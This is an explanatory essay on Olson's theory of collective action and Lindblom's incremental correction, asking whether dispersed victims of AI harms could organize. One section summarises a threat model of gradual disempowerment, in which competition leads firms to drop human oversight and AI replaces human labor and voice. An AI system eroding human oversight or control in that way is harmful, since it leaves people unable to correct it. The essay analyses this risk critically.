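# Olson's logic of collective action and the dispersed victims of AI harms

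## What does correction by bargaining among groups take for granted?

The logic of collective action is a theory about when people who share an interest will work together to pursue it. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the American economist Mancur Olson asked whether the members of a group would find it in their own interest to spend the time, effort and money needed to organize. The theory bears on artificial intelligence because some of the harms that people expect from AI would be spread thinly across very large populations, among people who have never met and may not know they have anything in common. Whether they could defend themselves depends on how democracies correct their mistakes.

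Charles Lindblom, a political scientist and economist at Yale, gave one of the best-known accounts of how governments correct mistakes. He held that they mostly do so piecemeal, with nobody in charge of the whole, as groups push back against whatever hurts them. He called this process partisan mutual adjustment. It is a persuasive description of ordinary politics, but much of its appeal depends on the assumption that the people who are hurt will object.

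### From injury to repair

Lindblom (1959), in *The science of "muddling" through*, illustrated the limits of planning with an administrator who has to make policy on inflation. Under the textbook method, he would list every relevant value (such as full employment, reasonable business profit and the protection of small savings), decide how much of each to trade for the others, set out all possible policies and choose the one that attains the most. No official has the time or knowledge to do this. A real one would settle on a simple aim, such as keeping prices level, and disregard most other values as beyond his present interest. He would also consider only policies that differ slightly from the current one. Lindblom called the exhaustive procedure the root method and the more limited one the branch method. He defended the branch method even though it leaves out consequences that may matter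 a great deal to someone.

In *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures*, Lindblom (1961) defended officials who ignore some effects of a policy on the grounds that someone else will attend to them. In his example, the President and some advisers agree on a large expansion of highway spending, with national defense, congestion and economic development in mind. They ignore the effects on road deaths, the profits of existing toll roads, homes and recreational areas in the path of the new roads, and church attendance. When the program reaches Congress, spokesmen for the states or the toll-road authorities raise some of these matters and obtain changes. Other interests wait and take their complaints to the officials who carry out the program. Years later, churchmen notice that too many people are out driving on Sundays and look for ways to counter the habit. They may never connect it with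 the highway program, and Lindblom thought they did not have to.

Each correction follows much the same sequence. A policy injures a group, which protests, bargains or takes countermeasures. Other groups adapt, and the next small change in policy repairs part of the damage. Lindblom argued that when new policies stay close to familiar ones, a group can more easily anticipate what others will do and correct an injury that has already happened.

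Very little of this bargaining requires people to meet. Lindblom defined partisan mutual adjustment as adjustment among decision-makers who share no common criteria, differ in the values they think important, and need not cooperate or even recognize a common problem. A group may ignore its effects on others and leave them to cope (which he called atomistic adjustment), avoid policies that would hurt another group (deferential adjustment), or try to persuade, threaten, make promises, build alliances and obstruct (strategic adjustment). He generalized the idea in his book *The Intelligence of Democracy* (1965). According to the graduate students' notes archived as Wikisum's *Lindblom*, he held there that people can coordinate without a coordinator, a dominant common purpose or a complete set of rules, much as pedestrians pass one another on the right without being told to.

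Income distribution was one of his examples. No part of the American government of the 1950s took a comprehensive view of it. A policy still emerged from adjustments among farm groups, labor unions, school boards, tax authorities, and housing, health and highway agencies. Income problems that one of them neglected became central for another.

### Who keeps watch

The repair requires somebody to speak for each neglected value, as Lindblom openly acknowledged. He first supposed an ideal division of labor in which every value that one agency neglects is a major concern of at least one other. Every interest would then have a watchdog, which could either redress damage by other agencies or anticipate and prevent it. He then claimed that the United States came close to this ideal, because people there can freely combine around almost any common interest and government agencies are sensitive to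 pressure from the resulting groups. "Almost every interest has its watchdog," he wrote in the 1959 article, in a passage reprinted in the blog post *Relevance as Well as Realism* (2012).

He immediately added that he was not "claiming that every interest has a sufficiently powerful watchdog," but he thought the system could often secure wider regard for the values of the whole society than any attempt at intellectual comprehensiveness. He also granted that one agency might destroy a value before another could act to protect it, or despite the other's efforts. He answered that important values can be lost under any form of organization, including central planning.

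In his qualification, Lindblom conceded only that some watchdogs are weak. He hardly doubted that they exist, because people are legally free to combine. He says little in the 1959 passage about whether people will use that freedom.

Two years later Lindblom was more exact about what the process needs. He hypothesized that any value that any group considers important can be made influential somewhere in policy-making. He argued that a small minority of active citizens could produce a satisfactory balance of interests, provided that their values, and the intensity with which they held them, were spread roughly as they are among all citizens who care about policy. This demanding condition fails if people with certain kinds of interest regularly do not become active. Those who bargain are then a skewed sample of the people with something at stake, and better bargaining among them will not fix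 that. Lindblom admitted that, for lack of research, nobody could yet say when the process works satisfactorily.

The political scientist David Truman had already offered a reason to think that the active minority would be representative enough. *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America* (Walker, 1983) sets out his 1951 argument that interest groups arise more or less spontaneously among people who suffer a common deprivation or frustration. When an economic or political change disturbs their lives, they begin to deal with one another and become aware of what they share, and if their concern grows intense enough they form an association. The new association may disturb other people, who organize in turn, and the waves of organizing continue until the system settles down again. People who share an interest but have not yet organized make up what Truman called a potential group.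 His account fits with Lindblom's, since it implies that a watchdog will appear once the injury is bad enough. It also invites the awkward inference that people who have not organized cannot have been hurt very much.

Olson argued that people may not organize even when they know they face a common threat. A collective good benefits every member of a group, including those who did not help obtain it. Each person can therefore leave the effort to the others, so a large group may stay unorganized even when its members together lose a great deal.

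If Olson was right, an observer can infer almost nothing about the size of a large group's injury from its silence. The interests without watchdogs would not be a random selection either. In Walker's summary, Olson showed that the costs of political participation differ greatly among social groups, which weakens Lindblom's hope that the active minority resembles everyone else. Walker cautions, citing the political scientist Terry Moe, that the contradiction between Truman and Olson may be illusory. Severe injury and weak incentives can both affect whether a group organizes, and how often one outweighs the other is an empirical question.

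Lindblom later conceded a different flaw. In *Politics and Markets* (1977), he argued that business holds a privileged position because governments depend on firms to invest and create jobs. The threat that firms will stop gives them what the blog Think in the Morning, summarizing the book, calls an indirect veto over policy. On this view, business has influence even without organizing, which is a separate problem from the one Olson described, in which people with a grievance fail to organize.

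The two problems call for different remedies. Making it easier for ordinary people to organize would partly solve Olson's problem, but officials would still have to worry about investment. In *Neo-Pluralism* (1983), Manley, a critic on the left, quotes a 1976 essay in which Lindblom and the political scientist Robert Dahl had already described businessmen's political role as different in kind from that of any interest group, and much more powerful. Manley complained that both men nevertheless kept recommending incremental change as a way to reach major structural reform.

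### Losses that come slowly

Lindblom's examples were roads, taxes and farm policy. His scheme is less suited to the kind of harm AI might cause gradually. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that even without a powerful AI system suddenly seizing control, people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their participation in each, and that the loss could become permanent.

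The argument is that these systems serve people tolerably well at present for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy, and the systems cannot run without human labor and thought. Wages and other payments for labor have made up around 60 percent of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70 percent of it, so most economic activity still depends on human work and human wants. Kulveit and colleagues think that people underrate the influence that comes from being needed, because nobody has ever seen it absent. If machines take over enough of the work, firms and governments will need people less, and people's deliberate steering will weaken as well, since a strike has little force when the employer can replace the strikers.

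In the paper's account, competition drives the process. A firm that insists on close human oversight will lose ground to one that hands decisions to faster systems, so even managers who dislike the trend will tend to follow it. This is an argument from incentives, not a measurement. It depends on AI becoming a better substitute for people across nearly all cognitive work, which no earlier technology has been. According to the paper, the end of the process could include human extinction, but a reader can doubt it would go that far and still take its early stages seriously.

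It helps to separate three losses within the thesis, because a person can suffer one of them without the others.

People lose *skill* when they can no longer do a piece of work, or can no longer judge whether it has been done well. Kulveit and colleagues describe one way this could begin before a machine has fully taken over a task: once firms and workers expect the task to be automated, both have less reason to invest in learning it, so human ability declines.

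People lose *voice* when institutions don't need to listen to them. The paper's example is a state that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits and so has little incentive to ensure that its citizens are represented.

People lose *relevance* when their labor or participation is no longer needed. A skilled worker may lose relevance suddenly when a cheaper substitute arrives, even though she is as capable as before. An accountant who spends her days approving a machine's figures may instead lose her skill while keeping her job and her vote.

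Correcting losses like these depends unusually heavily on the watchdog assumption, as the churchmen in the highway example show. Lindblom's scheme allows for long delays. He wrote that a neglected value will sometimes move no one to action until a decade later, when the danger to it has become clear. The churchmen could wait because they belonged to an organization that existed before the highways did, and its clergy had a professional reason to care about attendance and a chance to notice it every week. Whatever the churchmen lost in the meantime, they kept the ability to respond. People whose skills are slipping may have no such organization and no one whose job is to notice.

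Truman's mechanism also has trouble here, because it needs a disturbance and a slow loss may never provide one. Each year's change is slight, and people may welcome much of it as a convenience. In the milder of the paper's economic scenarios, people's share of economic influence shrinks during rapid growth and apparent prosperity, which would hide the change from them. Lindblom valued small steps because they make correction easy, but here they could keep each injury too small for anyone to bother protesting.

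Delay also does more damage when the harm weakens people's ability to correct it. A group needs some skill to recognize that a system is doing its work badly. It needs voice to get a hearing, and without relevance it has little to withhold in a negotiation. If these decline while nobody is organizing, the watchdog that eventually forms will be weaker than one formed ten years earlier. Kulveit and colleagues add that the pressures spread from one system to another. For instance, people might try to use the state to protect their economic position, while the companies that gain from replacing them use their growing wealth to push policy and public opinion the other way.

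Lindblom's reply still has some force against all this. Any form of organization can lose important values, and a central planning office would have to detect the same slow changes, probably with less reason to look for them than the people who are losing out. Lindblom was comparing bargaining among groups with the alternatives, and the gradual disempowerment thesis does not by itself show that another arrangement would do better. Its proponents say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process. But Lindblom assumed that the people who are losing out would eventually act on what they know, and he gave no reason why any one of them should act first.

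## Why do large groups with a shared interest often fail to act?

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume observed that two neighbors can agree to drain a meadow they own in common, because each can see that the project will fail if he drops out. He said that a thousand people could never manage it, because each would look for a pretext to leave the trouble and expense to the rest. Olson quotes the passage in *The Logic of Collective Action* and credits Hume with sensing the difference between small and large groups. He explains that difference somewhat differently, using simple algebra to compare what a member would have to spend with what that member would get back.

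A good is collective for a group if, once one member has it, nobody can feasibly withhold it from the others. The same thing can therefore be a collective good for some people and a private good for others. A parade is a collective good for people whose windows overlook the route, but a private good for those who can see it only from the stands and have to buy a ticket. A tariff is a collective good for the industry it protects, and its repeal would be one for the industry's customers.

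Economists had used the idea of a public good mainly to explain why governments must provide things like defense and policing. Olson pointed out that any shared goal fits the definition, so unions, trade associations and lobbies face the same difficulty as a government that wants to pay for an army.

### The farmer who holds back

Farmers who grow the same crop would all like a higher price, and they could get one if they all grew less. But a single farmer who cuts his output has almost no effect on the price. If the others don't cut theirs, the price falls anyway and he has less to sell. So each farmer grows as much as is profitable at the current price, and together they drive the price down.

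Economists generally accepted this account of competitive markets by 1965. Olson argued that those farmers face the same problem when they consider lobbying for a government price support. A campaign takes money, publicists and the farmers' own time. A farmer who contributes gives up his own money or time, while everyone who grows the crop gets the higher price. It would be strange if people who would not limit their output for the common good volunteered to support a lobby for the same purpose.

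In a large group, a sensible member need not keep paying for fear that if he quits, the others will quit too and the organization will collapse. If one of ten equal members leaves, each of the remaining nine must pay about 11 percent more to make up the difference, and they will certainly notice. If one of a million leaves, the others must each pay about 0.0001 percent more, and nobody will change his plans because of that.

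The textbook chapter *Getting Organized and Taking Action* gives a more everyday example of this problem, drawn from a real dispute over a plan to build a state prison in East Los Angeles. Two mothers who oppose the prison discuss whether to go to a protest. One argues that a large enough crowd will get on television. Her friend replies that if the crowd is that large, nobody will notice two more people.

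Another objection is that people join political causes out of feeling or conviction, which have little place in a market. Olson answered that patriotism is probably the strongest feeling of this kind, yet no major modern state has managed to live on voluntary contributions instead of taxes. The comparison is not decisive, because a state needs a great deal of money from each citizen and a campaign may need only a few cents. But it does show that people can value something highly, and know they depend on it, without paying for it voluntarily.

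### When one member will pay for everyone

Olson's formal model starts with one member deciding whether to provide the collective good alone. T is the amount of the good the group obtains. In Olson's example, property owners lobby for a tax rebate, and T is the rebate per dollar of assessed property. The cost, C, depends on T. The first unit is expensive because the group may have to set up an organization before it achieves anything. Further units are cheaper until the group's demands begin to look excessive and meet more resistance.

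V_g is the value of the good to the whole group, and V_i is its value to one member. That member's fraction of the group's gain is

F_i = V_i / V_g

An owner with a quarter of the property saves a quarter of the tax, so his F_i is 0.25. If he pays for the whole campaign, his net advantage is V_i − C, and he comes out ahead when V_i is greater than C. Dividing both sides by V_g gives Olson's condition:

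F_i > C / V_g

A member gains by paying for a campaign alone only if their share of the group's total benefit is larger than the campaign's cost divided by that total benefit. If a campaign costs a tenth of what it brings in, any member who gets more than a tenth of the benefit would gain by funding it alone.

A member who decides this way compares C with V_i, so the group's total gain doesn't affect the decision, however large it is.

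The member must also decide how much to buy. He will continue until a little more of the good costs him as much as it is worth to him:

F_i (dV_g/dT) = dC/dT

Here dV_g/dT is the extra benefit to the group from slightly more of the good, and dC/dT is the extra cost. The group as a whole would do best to continue until the full extra benefit equals the extra cost:

dV_g/dT = dC/dT

A member who buys some of a shared good counts only his own fraction of the benefit, so he buys too little. The other members may not make up the difference, even though all their fractions add up to one, because they get whatever he buys for free and may then not want to pay for more.

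### Why the largest member pays most

In a hypothetical town, for example, three people own 50, 30 and 20 percent of the property. Each percentage point of tax rebate is worth $100,000 to them together, and obtaining a rebate of T points costs $10,000 × T². A five-point rebate would be best for the group, leaving it $250,000 better off after costs.

The largest owner gets half the benefit, so he stops at 2.5 points, spending $62,500 to save $125,000 in tax. The other two would have stopped at 1.5 points and 1 point on their own. They already have more than that, so they pay nothing. The group's net gain is $187,500, three-quarters of what it could have been. The middle owner saves $75,000, and so gains more than the largest owner, who nets $62,500.

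Olson called this tendency the "exploitation" of the great by the small. He meant only that the burdens were out of proportion to the benefits, and drew no moral conclusion. The largest member cannot easily get the others to contribute by threatening to buy less of the collective good. He would lose more than they would if he did so, so they have little reason to believe him.

The simple model exaggerates how unequally members share the cost. A member who has spent heavily on the collective good has less money left and becomes more reluctant to spend, while those who got it free are better off and may buy a little more. Both effects, which Olson acknowledged, usually keep the largest member from paying for everything.

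Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, applied the model to military alliances and other international organizations. They predicted that members would devote too little to the common purpose and that larger members would pay more than their proportional share, and they presented supporting data from NATO and the United Nations. Zeckhauser (2015) explained that if two countries face the same threat and have the same income per head, the one that is twice as big benefits twice as much from each unit of protection, so it has a stronger reason to buy more. Large countries may also spend more because they want to run the alliance, so the pattern is consistent with the theory but doesn't prove it.

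A group of volunteers can reach the best amount of a shared good if its members split the cost of each additional unit in the same proportion as the benefit. Olson gives the example of a tenant farmer who pays for all the fertilizer and gives part of the crop to the landlord. If the tenant keeps half, he will stop buying fertilizer when another dollar's worth adds two dollars to the crop, although the two together would gain from using more. If they also split the fertilizer bill equally, he has no reason to stop so soon.

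### From a handful of members to millions

Olson sorted groups by what their members have reason to do, with numbers as a rough guide.

In a *privileged* group, at least one member gains enough from the collective good to pay its whole cost alone. The good will probably be provided, and the group may not need to organize. *Getting Organized and Taking Action* retells a story about the billionaire Howard Hughes, who liked to watch westerns late at night when he lived in Las Vegas. The local television station did not show them, so he bought the station and had it show them. Everyone else in the city who liked westerns could then watch them free. A privileged group can still fail if each member who could pay waits for another to do it, but Olson doubted that they would all keep making that mistake.

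In an *intermediate* group, no member gains enough from the collective good to pay for all of it, but the group is small enough that members notice whether others contribute. If a firm stops paying its share of a trade association, the bill rises for the rest, and they may stop too. A firm that foresees this may keep paying to save the association, or it may stop in the hope that the others will continue without it. Olson thought the theory could not settle which would happen. Such a group may or may not obtain the good, but it will need at least some tacit coordination to do so.

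In a *latent* group, one person's contribution makes no noticeable difference to anyone else, so nobody has a reason to react if that person gives nothing. According to Olson, such a group will not obtain the good unless an incentive separate from the good itself, such as a penalty for those who don't contribute or a reward for those who do, leads its members to contribute. In the economics dictionary entry *collective action*, Olson (2008) adds that members of a very large group have no reason even to bargain, because no one person's refusal changes what anyone else would gain by contributing.

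Intermediate groups therefore differ from latent groups in whether members can notice what one of them does. This usually depends on the number of members, but a group whose members have very unequal stakes may act when another of the same size would not. An existing organization can also make individual contributions more noticeable by publishing who has and has not paid, although Olson knew of no group that had done much more than this.

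Olson gave three separate reasons why larger groups are less likely to act, and all three can apply at once. First, each member's share of the benefit shrinks as the group grows, so there is less reward for doing anything on the group's behalf. Second, it becomes less likely that a few members together gain enough to cover the cost, or that they will watch and respond to one another as the members of a trade association do. Third, organizing costs more in total, though not necessarily per person, because there are more people to find, persuade and bargain with. Someone has to cover a minimum of this expense before the group gets anything, and that minimum is higher for a larger group.

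Later theorists have restated part of Olson's argument using game theory. *Getting Organized and Taking Action* models contributions as strategic substitutes, meaning that when one member gives more, the others give less. A new contributor therefore reduces what the existing members give, although the total usually rises somewhat.

Olson's claim that latent groups fail is partly empirical. He conceded a logical exception. If a good is so cheap that one person would buy some for himself, and millions of others then benefit at no extra cost, this large group will have a little of the good, though far less than would be best for it. Olson assumed that the collective goods large groups want nearly always cost more than any one member would gain, an assumption that has to be checked case by case. He could have excluded the exceptions by defining every group that succeeds as small, but that would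 have made the theory impossible to refute.

Olson's evidence on group size was suggestive at best. In a sample from a large bank, John James found that subgroups that took action averaged 6.5 members, while those that did not averaged 14. United States Senate subcommittees averaged 5.4 members at the time. In another study, groups of five boys generally performed better than groups of twelve. These figures may only show that large meetings are slow, and a committee of fourteen is far smaller than a latent group. Olson's example of corporate shareholders is closer to one. Thousands of small shareholders have the legal power to dismiss bad managers, but any one of them who led the effort would bear much of the trouble and receive only a tiny part of the gain. He noted that most attempts to remove managers come from people who want the managers' jobs.

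### Four firms and a hundred million citizens

In another invented example, a small group and a very large one have opposite interests. A government rule brings four firms $300 million each and costs 100 million people $15 each. The firms gain $1.2 billion in total and the public loses $1.5 billion, so the country would be better off without the rule. A campaign to keep the rule costs $20 million, as does a campaign to repeal it.

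| | One firm | One citizen |
|---|---|---|
| Member's stake (V_i) | $300 million | $15 |
| Group's stake (V_g) | $1.2 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Member's fraction (F_i) | 0.25 | 0.00000001 |
| Fraction needed to pay alone (C/V_g) | about 0.017 | about 0.013 |
| Value to the giver of a $10 donation | $150 | $0.0000075 |

Any one of the four firms could pay for the whole campaign and still come out $280 million ahead, which makes them what Olson calls a privileged group. The public has slightly more at stake in total, so a citizen would need a slightly smaller share of the total stake than a firm would for paying alone to be worthwhile, but a citizen's actual share is more than a million times too small.

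A citizen is more likely to consider giving $10 than paying for a whole national campaign. Suppose that a donation raises the chance of success in proportion to its share of the cost. Ten dollars is one two-millionth of $20 million, so it raises the chance of success by one in two million. She saves $15 if the campaign succeeds, so her donation is worth $15 divided by two million, which is less than a thousandth of a cent. If one of the firms spends $10 on its own campaign, that $10 is worth $150 to the firm.

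In real campaigns, the chance of success may not rise in proportion to donations. Money may achieve nothing until it reaches a certain level, or the first few thousand dollars may have most of the effect. But for a $10 donation to pay for itself, it would have to raise the chance of success by about 67 percentage points, and no small donor has that much influence over a national campaign. Even learning about the rule may not be worth the citizen's time, because if she earns more than $15 an hour, an hour of reading costs her more than the rule does.

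The four firms can lobby together even though they may be fierce rivals in the market. Olson distinguished between goods that members must divide among themselves and goods that more people can enjoy without taking anything from the rest. When firms agree to keep prices high, a single firm outside the agreement can expand and take their customers, so nearly all of them have to join. But when firms lobby for a favorable law, one that contributes nothing usually does not reduce what the others get. Three of the four could therefore run the campaign without the fourth, and would have less reason to fear a holdout than in a price agreement.

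### Why agreement is not enough

The public can fail to act even when everyone knows about the rule and wants to be rid of it. Olson assumed in his model that everyone agreed on the goal and on the best way to reach it, to show that the problem would remain even then. Real groups usually do disagree, which makes the problem worse.

In the example, 20 cents from every citizen would pay for the campaign. If it succeeded, each citizen would save $15, which is 75 times her contribution. Even if all 100 million knew and agreed on this, any one of them could still reason that if the others pay, she will save $15 whether or not she sends her 20 cents, and that if they don't, her 20 cents will be wasted. Someone also has to collect the money, and a letter asking for 20 cents would cost more than that to mail.

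A friendly critic suggested to Olson that an organization could ask its members for pledges and go ahead only if nearly all of them signed. Olson replied that a member would still have no reason to sign unless her own pledge determined whether the plan went ahead. If the organization required every pledge, each one would be decisive, so any member could demand a bribe for signing. If enough members tried this, the plan would fail.

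People who agree on a goal can also fail to act on it outside politics. Everyone may want inflation to stop, and people could stop it by all spending less, but nobody expects them to do so voluntarily. Olson saw no reason to expect the same people to organize politically to stop it either.

Olson claimed that even unselfishness would not help. A farmer who cared more about other farmers than about himself would still not cut his output to raise their prices, because none of them would notice the difference. Olson compared him to a man trying to hold back a flood with a pail.

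This part of the argument is much weaker than the rest. The citizen's $10 donation was worth less than a thousandth of a cent to her, but on the same assumption it was worth $750 to the public, since it raised the chance of saving $1.5 billion by one in two million. Although no individual would notice his share, $750 is a large return on $10, and a donor who valued a dollar in a stranger's pocket at even two cents would have reason to give. Whether such a donor gives depends on whether she believes that small donations affect the outcome at all.

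Olson's best reply is that people generally ignore effects below a certain size. He used the same idea to explain why people vote. A single vote almost never changes a result, but voting takes so little effort that many people disregard the effort. He quotes Samuel Johnson's remark that supporters of England's exiled royal family would not give twenty shillings to bring it back, but would win by twenty to one if a vote could decide the matter. Members of a large group may therefore vote even when the group cannot pay for an office or a lobbyist.

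### The groups that suffer in silence

The book ends with what Olson called the "forgotten groups," which "suffer in silence," have no lobby and take no action. He named migrant farm laborers, white-collar workers, taxpayers, consumers, the multitudes who want peace, and everyone who would be better off without inflation and depression. These groups are among the largest in the country and have some of its most vital interests, but the size of those interests was no reason to expect them to organize. He admitted that less was known about them than about any other kind of group.

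A large group's silence is only weak evidence for Olson's theory. Olson would predict it, but people also stay quiet when they don't much mind a loss or have never heard of it.

In the later dictionary entry, Olson wrote that there was no major country where most consumers belonged to an organization that worked mainly in their interest, and that the unemployed were not organized for collective action anywhere. Unlike people with jobs, the unemployed do not naturally gather in one place. He found the same point in Adam Smith, who observed in 1776 that townspeople combine easily because they live close together, while country people, "dispersed in distant places, cannot easily combine together." Better roads and communications have since reduced that disadvantage in rich countries, but they do not increase any one person's share of a collective benefit.

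## How do some large groups organize anyway?

In 1965, American farmers, doctors and industrial workers were all very large groups with strong lobbies. Olson conceded that this seemed to contradict his theory. He argued that people joined the organizations behind these lobbies for their other services, such as bargaining with employers or selling insurance.

A latent group needs separate rewards and penalties, which Olson called selective incentives. A job, a fine or an insurance policy can serve as one because it can apply to one person and not another. An organization that controls such incentives can collect money from its members and spend part of it on lobbying, which is then a by-product of its other business.

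### Making everyone pay

Unions have relied mostly on compulsion. In a closed shop the employer hires only union members, and in a union shop workers must join once hired. Unions want such rules because a worker who stays at work during a strike earns at least his usual wage while the strikers earn nothing, and he still shares in any raise they win. Olson thought this incentive to keep working explained the violence of early American strikes better than ideology did. Employers had more reason to fear communists and anarchists than to fear moderate unions, yet the moderate unions' strikes were more violent.

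By Olson's account, arrangements that made membership very hard to avoid covered roughly 95 percent of unionized workers. Union membership had also grown fastest when unions were winning such arrangements. It rose from 447,000 in 1897 to 2,072,000 in 1904, while strikes for union recognition rose from 140 a year to 748. The Wagner Act of 1935 obliged employers to bargain with any union that won a majority vote of their workers and expressly allowed the closed shop. In 1937 alone, union membership grew by 55 percent. Olson called this evidence only suggestive. Growing unions may call more strikes for recognition, and these were also years of rising employment, when workers could bargain harder for anything they wanted.

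Olson's better evidence is that workers voted to make union membership compulsory. The sponsors of the Taft-Hartley Act apparently expected workers to reject the union shop in a secret ballot, so the act required one. In the first four months, unions lost only four of 664 elections, and more than 90 percent of the employees voted for compulsory membership. Yet researchers who studied local unions often found fewer than 5 percent of the members at meetings. In one district of the machinists' union, members told interviewers that attendance had dropped "something awful" since the union stopped fining people who stayed away. Only 29 percent were satisfied with the turnout. The interviewers thought the members were inconsistent, since they could have fixed the problem by going. Olson disagreed, because each member wanted meetings to be well attended but knew that his own attendance made no difference,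 much as people vote for taxes and then pay as little as the law allows.

Only some organizations can use compulsion. A union that bargains with an employer can press him to make membership a condition of the job, but a union that only lobbies has no employer to press. Citizens of a democracy would also find compulsory membership in a political organization very strange. Olson used this difference to explain why nineteenth-century American unions that concentrated on politics and utopian reform did not last, while the American Federation of Labor, which concentrated on bargaining, did. Governments compel membership in some professional associations. For example, many state legislatures require every practicing lawyer to belong to the state bar association.

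### When the compulsion ends

If unions depend on compulsion, they should collapse without it. Right-to-work laws forbid contracts that make workers join or pay a union, and Olson predicted that enforcing them "would bring about the death of trade unions." He did not think the existing laws had tested this prediction, because states seldom enforced them and almost all the states that had them were nonindustrial. A nonindustrial state might have few union members with or without such a law, so simply comparing states with and without these laws would exaggerate the laws' effect.

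During the Second World War, the government tried to prevent strikes by imposing a compromise in many disputes. Union members had to stay in the union until the next contract, but they had an "escape period" in which to leave before the rule took effect. This was a small test of whether they would stay voluntarily. The lawyer Joseph Rosenfarb, whom Olson quotes in a footnote, reported that only an insignificant fraction of 1 percent left. Olson answered that totalitarian governments also claim 99 percent of the vote.

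That reply is too hasty. Workmates may well have pressured anyone who thought of leaving, and staying took no effort. But a worker who left would have saved his dues and kept the union wage, so by Olson's reasoning many should have left. The episode suggests that people who already belong to an organization may remain in it even when they would not have taken the trouble to join.

*Janus v. AFSCME* (2018) created a much larger test. Many states had allowed unions of state and local government employees to charge nonmembers for the cost of bargaining on their behalf. The Supreme Court ruled that these unions could no longer collect money from workers who had not agreed to pay, which put public employees throughout the country under right-to-work conditions.

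Large public-sector unions have survived the ruling, so Olson's prediction was wrong if he meant it literally. How much the ruling weakened them is less clear. The number of workers paying a union fell at once because nonmembers stopped paying fees, but those workers had never joined, so the drop doesn't show whether members quit. Some members would also have left anyway, through retirement or job cuts. A fair test would compare the change in membership in states where the ruling changed the law with the change among similar workers in states that had already banned the fees. If membership fell more in the first group, the difference would be a reasonable estimate of how much compulsion had supported membership.

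Most unions offer some private benefits, so a union's survival does not show that its members pay out of solidarity either. Unions help members with complaints about overtime, unpleasant assignments or arbitrary foremen. The law requires a union to represent nonmembers fairly too, but Olson remarked that a nonmember may suspect his complaint will be the last one anybody acts on.

### Something to sell

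An organization that cannot compel people to join can offer them something they would buy anyway. The Amalgamated Society of Engineers, founded in Britain in 1851, paid its members benefits for sickness, unemployment and old age, and became the country's first viable large national union. American railroad unions sold accident insurance when the work was so dangerous that many insurers would not cover it. Private insurers and government programs later offered much of the same protection, and by the 1960s only a few American unions could support themselves this way.

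A private benefit can fund a lobby only if it is worth more to members than it costs to supply, by at least the amount that goes to the lobby. Suppose the cheapest insurance policy a farmer can find costs $100 a year, and a farm organization can supply the same policy for $80. It can charge $95 and put $15 into lobbying, and the farmer still saves $5 by joining. If another company sells the policy for $80, he can buy it there and benefit from the lobbying without paying for it. The organization therefore needs some advantage that competitors can't easily copy. Olson acknowledged that a business in a perfectly competitive market would have no surplus to spend on lobbying, but he thought such markets were rare. A lobby can also help create the surplus by winning tax breaks for the business that supports it.

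Doctors had strong private reasons to belong to their medical societies. A doctor accused of malpractice could count on fellow members to testify for him, while a doctor outside the society might find them testifying for the patient. Insurers charged nonmembers more. Many hospitals would not take on doctors who did not belong to the local society. The American Medical Association also published a journal that 89 percent of Michigan's doctors received, according to a survey there.

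College professors got their journals and conferences from the learned societies in their own fields, while a separate body, the American Association of University Professors, looked after their common interests. Professors could therefore get what they needed for their careers without paying for a lobby. The association had 66,645 members at the start of 1965, and Olson thought it could rival the doctors' association if it took over the work of the learned societies.

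The history of the American Farm Bureau Federation comes closer to a test, because its private benefits changed while its lobbying continued. The Farm Bureau grew up around county agents, government employees who gave farmers technical advice. It had 466,000 members in 1921. Over the next decade it did more for farmers in Washington and helped set up cooperatives, yet its membership fell to 163,000 by 1933. Olson blamed an agreement that stopped county agents from recruiting for the Farm Bureau and made it easier for nonmembers to get the agents' help. Hard times for farmers may also have contributed.

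Illinois was an exception. The state's Farm Bureau owned insurance and farm-supply companies, and the insurance companies generally insured only farmers who belonged or were willing to join. The supply companies sold to anyone but normally paid patronage dividends, refunds based on how much a customer had bought, only to members. For many farmers, the refunds were worth more than the dues. In 1925 the Illinois organization had a tenth fewer members than its counterpart in Iowa, but by 1933 it had twice as many. Other states copied the plan, and national membership reached 1,275,000 in 1947 and passed 1.5 million in the 1950s. Two of the country's largest car insurers, State Farm and Nationwide, began by selling to farmers in partnership with the Farm Bureau.

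Olson found that the Farm Bureau seemed to grow fastest in periods when, judging by polls and elections, its policies were least popular with farmers. This fits the by-product theory, but it is also a reason to doubt that such a lobby speaks for its members. A farmer who joins for the insurance will usually stay even if he dislikes the lobbying, so the leaders can pursue aims of their own. The farmers had what Lindblom called a watchdog, but they had little control over its policies.

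### Where people notice who is missing

People also contribute because their friends would think less of them if they didn't. Approval and ostracism are selective incentives, and they take few resources to provide. Olson argued that they work mainly where members meet face to face. He observed that in a farming community, the farmer who grows the most usually has the highest standing, even though he does more than any of his neighbors to lower the price they all receive.

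A large group can use this kind of pressure if it is a federation of small ones. The first American unions were local, and they appeared in building, printing and shoemaking, where workshops were small, decades before there were lasting national unions. In a union small enough to meet in a pub, as early English unions often did, members can notice who stays away and put pressure on him. A national union can then keep its locals by giving them things they cannot easily provide for themselves. National unions lent their locals expert staff, kept a central strike fund, and helped members who moved to another town find work there.

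This route weakened as workplaces grew. By the 1960s many locals had over a thousand members, too many for everyone to know everyone else. Some tried to restore the fellowship through social events. Researchers found that it was not unusual for a local to spend a tenth of its treasury on a single event "so that the members will feel they're getting something for their dues." Veterans' organizations did better because their local branches ran clubs and dance halls that were generally open only to members and their guests.

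Olson conceded that constant propaganda in newspapers and broadcasts might, over time, create the same pressure among strangers. But somebody has to pay for the propaganda, and a group that could raise the money would already be organized.

### Leaders who expect a return

In the first edition of his book, Olson said little about the people who build organizations. Several readers thought this was a serious gap, including the economist Richard Wagner in 1966 and the political scientist Robert Salisbury in 1969. In an appendix added in 1971, Olson took up their idea of the political entrepreneur, who puts in the work and money to organize a group in return for a career, an office, an income or influence.

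In a small group, an entrepreneur helps mainly by settling the members' bargaining over who pays what. Each member may hold out for a better deal or threaten never to pay, and they all lose something while they argue. An entrepreneur they trust or fear can guess who is bluffing, propose a division of the costs that leaves everyone better off, and keep part of the gain.

None of this works in a latent group, whose members have no reason to bargain with anyone. But the total gain from organizing them may be enormous, so many people will try. Olson thought those who succeed do so mainly by inventing new selective incentives, as the lawyer Donald Kirkpatrick did when he designed the Farm Bureau's businesses in Illinois. City political machines used a simpler incentive to get their workers to turn out the vote, the hope of a job in city hall. The national parties had much less to offer ordinary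 supporters, and between 1924 and 1928 the Democrats did not even keep a national headquarters.

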